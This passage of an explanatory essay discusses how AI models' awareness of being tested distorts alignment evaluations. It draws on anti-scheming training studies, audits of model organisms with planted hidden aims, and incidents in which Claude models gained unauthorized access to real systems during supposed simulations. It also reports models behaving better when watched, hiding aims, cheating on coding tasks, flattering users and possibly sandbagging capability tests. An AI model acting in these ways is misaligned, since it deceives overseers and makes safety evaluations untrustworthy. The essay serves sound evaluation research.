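| Tests in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 80% |
| Covert actions when it suspects a test | 2% | 2% |
| Covert actions when it does not | 12% | 12% |
| Covert actions in all tests | 10% | 4% |

Covert actions fall by 60%, and raters could label every one correctly. Yet users would see no improvement, because the model has no reason to suspect their requests.

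Looking only at tasks that the model did not suspect were tests would reveal the problem here, but this method is unreliable. Suspicion arises after training, so the set of unsuspected tests may differ between versions of the model. If the trained model recognizes every test that strongly tempts it to cheat, only mildly tempting ones remain, and covert actions will be rare in those whatever the training did. Changing the model's suspicion while keeping the tasks the same avoids this difficulty.

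Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind in their September 2025 anti-scheming study. They trained models against scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that misbehavior increased when the researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that the anti-scheming training also generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

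The first result is evidence that awareness suppressed misbehavior, so a low rate of covert actions in tests is partly due to the model suspecting a test. How much of an improvement awareness explains also depends on how much more often the trained model suspects a test. In the table, suspicion lowers the rate of covert actions by 10 percentage points and becomes 60 points more common, which accounts for the whole 6-point fall. If suspicion had become only 10 points more common, it would account for 1 point.

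Researchers therefore need to measure suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two measures. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when someone asks. Measuring prompted awareness requires transcripts of real use for comparison, because a model that calls everything a test has not shown that it can tell the difference.

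*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used both measures on models trained to behave differently under oversight. The trained model generally didn't mention being tested in its reasoning. When asked, the original model called nearly every episode a test. Fine-tuning on documents and example responses made this answer much less common, and reinforcement learning then made it more common again, though not as common as it was originally. Because each stage of training changed how the model perceived the same tests, a team comparing versions from different stages can't assume that the link between behavior in tests and behavior in use stayed the same.

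A measure of unprompted awareness can miss a great deal. In tests of two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any mention of the grader.

### Which way suspicion pushes

A scheming model would behave better when it suspected a test. Baek and colleagues propose that some models instead misbehave because they expect safety researchers to find it interesting. They told models that the conversation was a real deployment with real users, then asked whether it was a test. The models still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model this suspicious should also have behaved well when told it was deployed, but earlier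 experiments had found misbehavior in that setting.

The argument is not decisive. Models suspected a test least often when told they were deployed, and the scheming explanation requires only that difference, not a complete absence of suspicion. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might not act on cues it considered unreliable.

Their second piece of evidence comes from the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B. Features associated with concern about ratings were 75% more active on responses from monitored conversations than on responses from unmonitored ones, while features associated with getting caught were 7% more active. But GPT-OSS-20B was processing responses from an existing dataset, so its activations are weak evidence of why the model that generated them behaved as it did. The proposal is still important for measurement because, if it is right for some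 models, tests overstate those models' misbehavior.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's behavior may depend on features of a test because it learned a brittle habit or because it pursues different objectives in different settings, and that the two look the same within the test. Either one makes the test an unreliable guide to behavior in use, and a team can discover this without knowing which is the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a fix. More varied tests may fix a brittle habit, but a model that is looking for signs of a test will use whatever signs remain.

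Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a model might recognize a statement about its grader in the prompt as a test. This is an improvement, but the conflict between grader and user can still look contrived. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues picked such transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

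### Rare severe acts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Wrongly believing that a situation is a test may therefore make a model's conduct more dangerous.

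Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found these in August 2026 while collecting material for an outside reviewer, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

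This is much better evidence than a random sample could give for acts this rare, but it depends on how many incidents the search would catch. The search found all four known incidents, but at the 95% level that result is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of incidents. The true share could be even lower, because this calculation treats the four as a random sample of all incidents, and they may be the easiest kind to find. The first stage would also miss any severe act that left no sign of internet access.

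The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate such rates without waiting for the acts to happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would track the structure a model acquires during training, use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior, and calculate the probability of catastrophic failure for a given range of inputs. The method would need an accurate description of the inputs the model will receive in use, but no example of the failure. Winer also wants to optimize the model against the estimate, which would reward any change that exploits the estimate's errors. The plan is still a research programme, and developers cannot use it yet.

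### Calibrating on planted traits

If nobody can tell whether an ordinary model has a hidden aim, researchers can train a model to have one and see whether their methods find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the lab animals that biologists study. Because the researchers know which traits they planted, they can measure the share that a method misses.

Suppose an audit finds 90% of planted traits and never raises a false alarm. If 10% of new models have a dangerous hidden trait, and the audit finds these as often as planted ones, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of having one. But if the audit finds only 30% of traits that arise naturally, the chance is 7.2%, so passing is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

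Planted traits may well be easier to find. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, describes the faults of one of the best model organisms, a model secretly trained to please the reward models used in its training. Its developers gave it documents that more or less state its trait, so an auditor who finds one understands most of the case. The long and unusual training also made the model less coherent than a realistic one. Marks estimates that building the model took one person 8 to 12 months, though he thought a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

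Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied to Marks that current models are generally bad at concealing secret aims, so simply provoking them into behavior that reveals them works well. He does not expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. A method could therefore succeed on today's model organisms because they are bad at concealment.

Marks also wants tests on naturally occurring faults, such as the cheating on coding tasks by Claude Sonnet 3.7 or the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Auditors could examine each model as it was before release and see whether they find the faults that were discovered later. This would be a useful check on the planted cases. But people noticed these faults in ordinary use, so they are poor substitutes for an aim that a model hides successfully.

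### Whether auditing should have a score

Marks goes further and proposes using success on planted traits to measure the field's progress. Researchers would give different tools to auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate a model for hidden problems. They would run the agents many times on standard model organisms and count a tool as progress if it raised the success rate. In Anthropic's first experiments of this kind, interpretability tools and a search tool for training data seemed to help most. Marks argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people decide which research counts as promising.

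The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed strongly. He argued that major scientific advances introduce new concepts that no existing metric can compare with the old ones, and that it is very hard to predict which problems an advance will solve. He thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimize proxies that other people designed.

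Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. But he replied that Ngo's argument counted against proposing any concrete problem, whether or not it came with a metric, and that critics should examine the particular metric he had suggested. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of understanding, as when the physicists of 1945 showed that their theories were sound by building the atomic bomb.

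The success rate on planted traits is a surrogate for success on natural ones, and Marks's proposal would have a whole field optimize it. This is useful only if tools that improve one also improve the other. We have too few natural cases with known answers to estimate how often they do, so Ngo's worry is reasonable. Marks himself warns of techniques that work only on model organisms. In a comment on the same post, Fabien Roger expected most methods to succeed nearly always or almost never on a given model organism. If he is right, the score is most useful for rejecting tools that can't find even a planted trait. A rise from 50% to 60% would be weak evidence that a tool makes real models safer.

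### Several measures, and bounds

Combining measures helps if they fail for different reasons. If three audits each miss 20% of hidden traits and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same trait only 0.8% of the time. But if 10% of models with a hidden trait recognize every audit and behave well in all of them, each audit can still miss 20% overall while all three fail together about 10% of the time, and a fourth audit of the same kind would hardly help.

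A developer should therefore look for measures that don't all depend on the model's behavior in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring real use removes the need to infer behavior in use from behavior in tests. But the monitor's own errors then become a problem again, and a model that conceals its reasoning can increase them.

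When no assumption about suspicion seems safe, a team can report a range. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 40% of tests and does harm in 1% of the others. Nobody knows what it would have done in the 40% if it hadn't been suspicious, so its rate of harm without suspicion over the whole set could be anywhere from 0.6% (no harm in those tests) to 40.6% (harm in all of them). Such a wide range rarely shows which of two versions is safer. If the team redesigned the tests so that the model suspected only 5% of them, and the rate in the others stayed at 1%, the range would shrink to between about 1% and 6%. Making the tests less recognizable would narrow the range far more than collecting more labels.

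If we assume that suspicion never makes behavior worse, the lower end of the range rises to the rate of harm observed in all the tests. Baek and colleagues' hypothesis and the incidents in Anthropic's supposed simulation are both reasons to doubt this.

### How an outside reviewer weighed the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the assessment.

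Real use gives direct evidence about the target, as a confirmatory trial does for a drug, but only if someone would notice an incident. The January 2026 break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. It happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's evidence about public use, but it shows that a serious act can go unnoticed for months in a company's own records.

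Anthropic claims in its August report that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The company is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and it lists as a limitation that models may be aware of testing more often than it believes. thezvi objects that this awareness would undermine the assessment most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. He also points out that one such context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

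*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

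The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR assessed the report's argument and did not retest the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

METR bases its conclusion on what a model could do rather than what it would do. A model with limited capabilities can do only limited harm, whatever its aims, so the conclusion can hold even if the alignment assessment is weak. But capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it. The limit on harm also rises as models become more capable, and developers then need the alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.
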